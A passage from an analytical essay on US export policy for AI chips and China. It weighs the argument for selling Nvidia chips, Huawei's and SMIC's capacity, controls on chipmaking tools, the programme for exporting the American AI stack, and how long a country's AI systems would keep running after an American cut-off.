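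Until November 2026, customers who were denied American chips turned to Chinese chipmakers less often than Huang's argument suggests, because many rented American chips abroad instead. The new rule makes renting abroad harder, so his second premise is now more likely to hold. HarmonyOS is a partial precedent, since losing Google's services gave Huawei a strong reason to finish a system it was already developing.

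Beijing's import policy weakens the case for selling chips to China, because American permission to sell does little to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology if their own government won't let them buy it. The United States began approving some H200 exports in 2026, but Chinese officials withheld approval for a shipment of about 600,000, according to a Reuters report cited by Kok and colleagues. An H200 computes as fast as an H100, so that shipment had about two thirds of the computing power of Huawei's entire output for the year. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the chip to China.

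The refusal also suggests that Chinese officials think Huang is partly right. If sales of Nvidia's chips did not hurt Huawei and its domestic competitors, Beijing would have little reason to turn away so much compute during a shortage, though it may also have been bargaining with Washington. Supporters of sales can reply that China became this determined only after the Americans showed that they were willing to cut it off. That is probably partly true, but the effort began well before the controls of 2022. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, and Huawei introduced CANN in 2018.

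The third premise of the case for denial is the strongest for now. SMIC is almost at full capacity and buyers are already waiting for chips, so a new customer can only take the place of an existing one. But Huawei might learn more from an expert customer such as DeepSeek than from a state-owned company that bought its chips out of duty, so its software could improve even if its chip sales didn't grow.

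This premise will weaken as China builds more factories. Full order books make it easier to raise money for new production lines, and a chipmaker with spare capacity in 2029 would benefit a great deal from customers who couldn't buy from Nvidia. On the present evidence, denying chips to Chinese developers reduces their compute over the next two years by more than it adds to Chinese production. This is much less certain to be true in five years.

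The argument for selling chips to China doesn't extend to the machines that make them. Buying an Nvidia chip gives a Chinese company one less reason to buy from Huawei, but a lithography machine sold to a Chinese factory can be used to make more chips for Huawei. It is therefore consistent to support selling China finished chips while denying it advanced tools and memory. Controls on tools also give Chinese toolmakers more customers, as the orders for Aishengna's machines show, but these companies start much further behind.

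### Exporting the American stack

The United States is also trying to sell its AI stack to other countries. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create a programme for exporting complete packages. Groups of companies propose a package for a particular country or region, which must include chips, servers, networking and cloud services, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications for fields such as health care or farming. Selected packages can receive government loans, guarantees and diplomatic support. The order's stated aim is to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

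The programme is meant to extend the network effect behind CUDA. If a country's universities, ministries and companies all learn to use American systems, a later offer from Huawei has to be good enough to justify retraining people and rewriting software. Huawei can barely supply its customers at home, so American companies currently face little competition for large projects.

The November rule makes the programme harder to sell in some of the countries where it might do well. Buyers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence for advanced chips, unless an American company will own or run the data centre. That exemption favours the big American cloud companies. It also pushes governments that wanted to own their AI systems towards renting them from a foreign company, which makes those governments more vulnerable to being cut off.

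How much a country could keep running after a cut-off depends on which parts it holds itself:

| Part of the package | After a cut-off |
|---|---|
| Chips in the country's own data centres | Work until they break |
| CUDA and drivers | Installed copies still run, but without updates, and Nvidia can end the licence |
| PyTorch, vLLM and Linux | Carry on as before |
| Open-weight models | Carry on as before |
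| Closed models | Stop when the developer refuses requests |
| Cloud services run by an American company | Stop when the company closes the account |

The last two can fail within hours. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned it. Nayara went to court, and Microsoft restored its services about a week later. Microsoft, an American company, could cut off an Indian refiner over European sanctions because it controlled the accounts.

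Chips would last much longer. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days. If every fault had permanently disabled a chip, which is too pessimistic, about 9% would have failed in a year. At that rate, a country with no spares would still have roughly three quarters of its chips after three years. It could lose more if the cooling or network equipment failed and nobody nearby knew how to repair it.

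A country could therefore keep a useful system running for years if it owned the chips, employed people who could maintain them and had an open-weight model ready to replace the closed one. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so a country that lost access to American models might well switch to Qwen or DeepSeek while still using Nvidia's chips. But it would be limited to the compute it had on the day of the cut-off.
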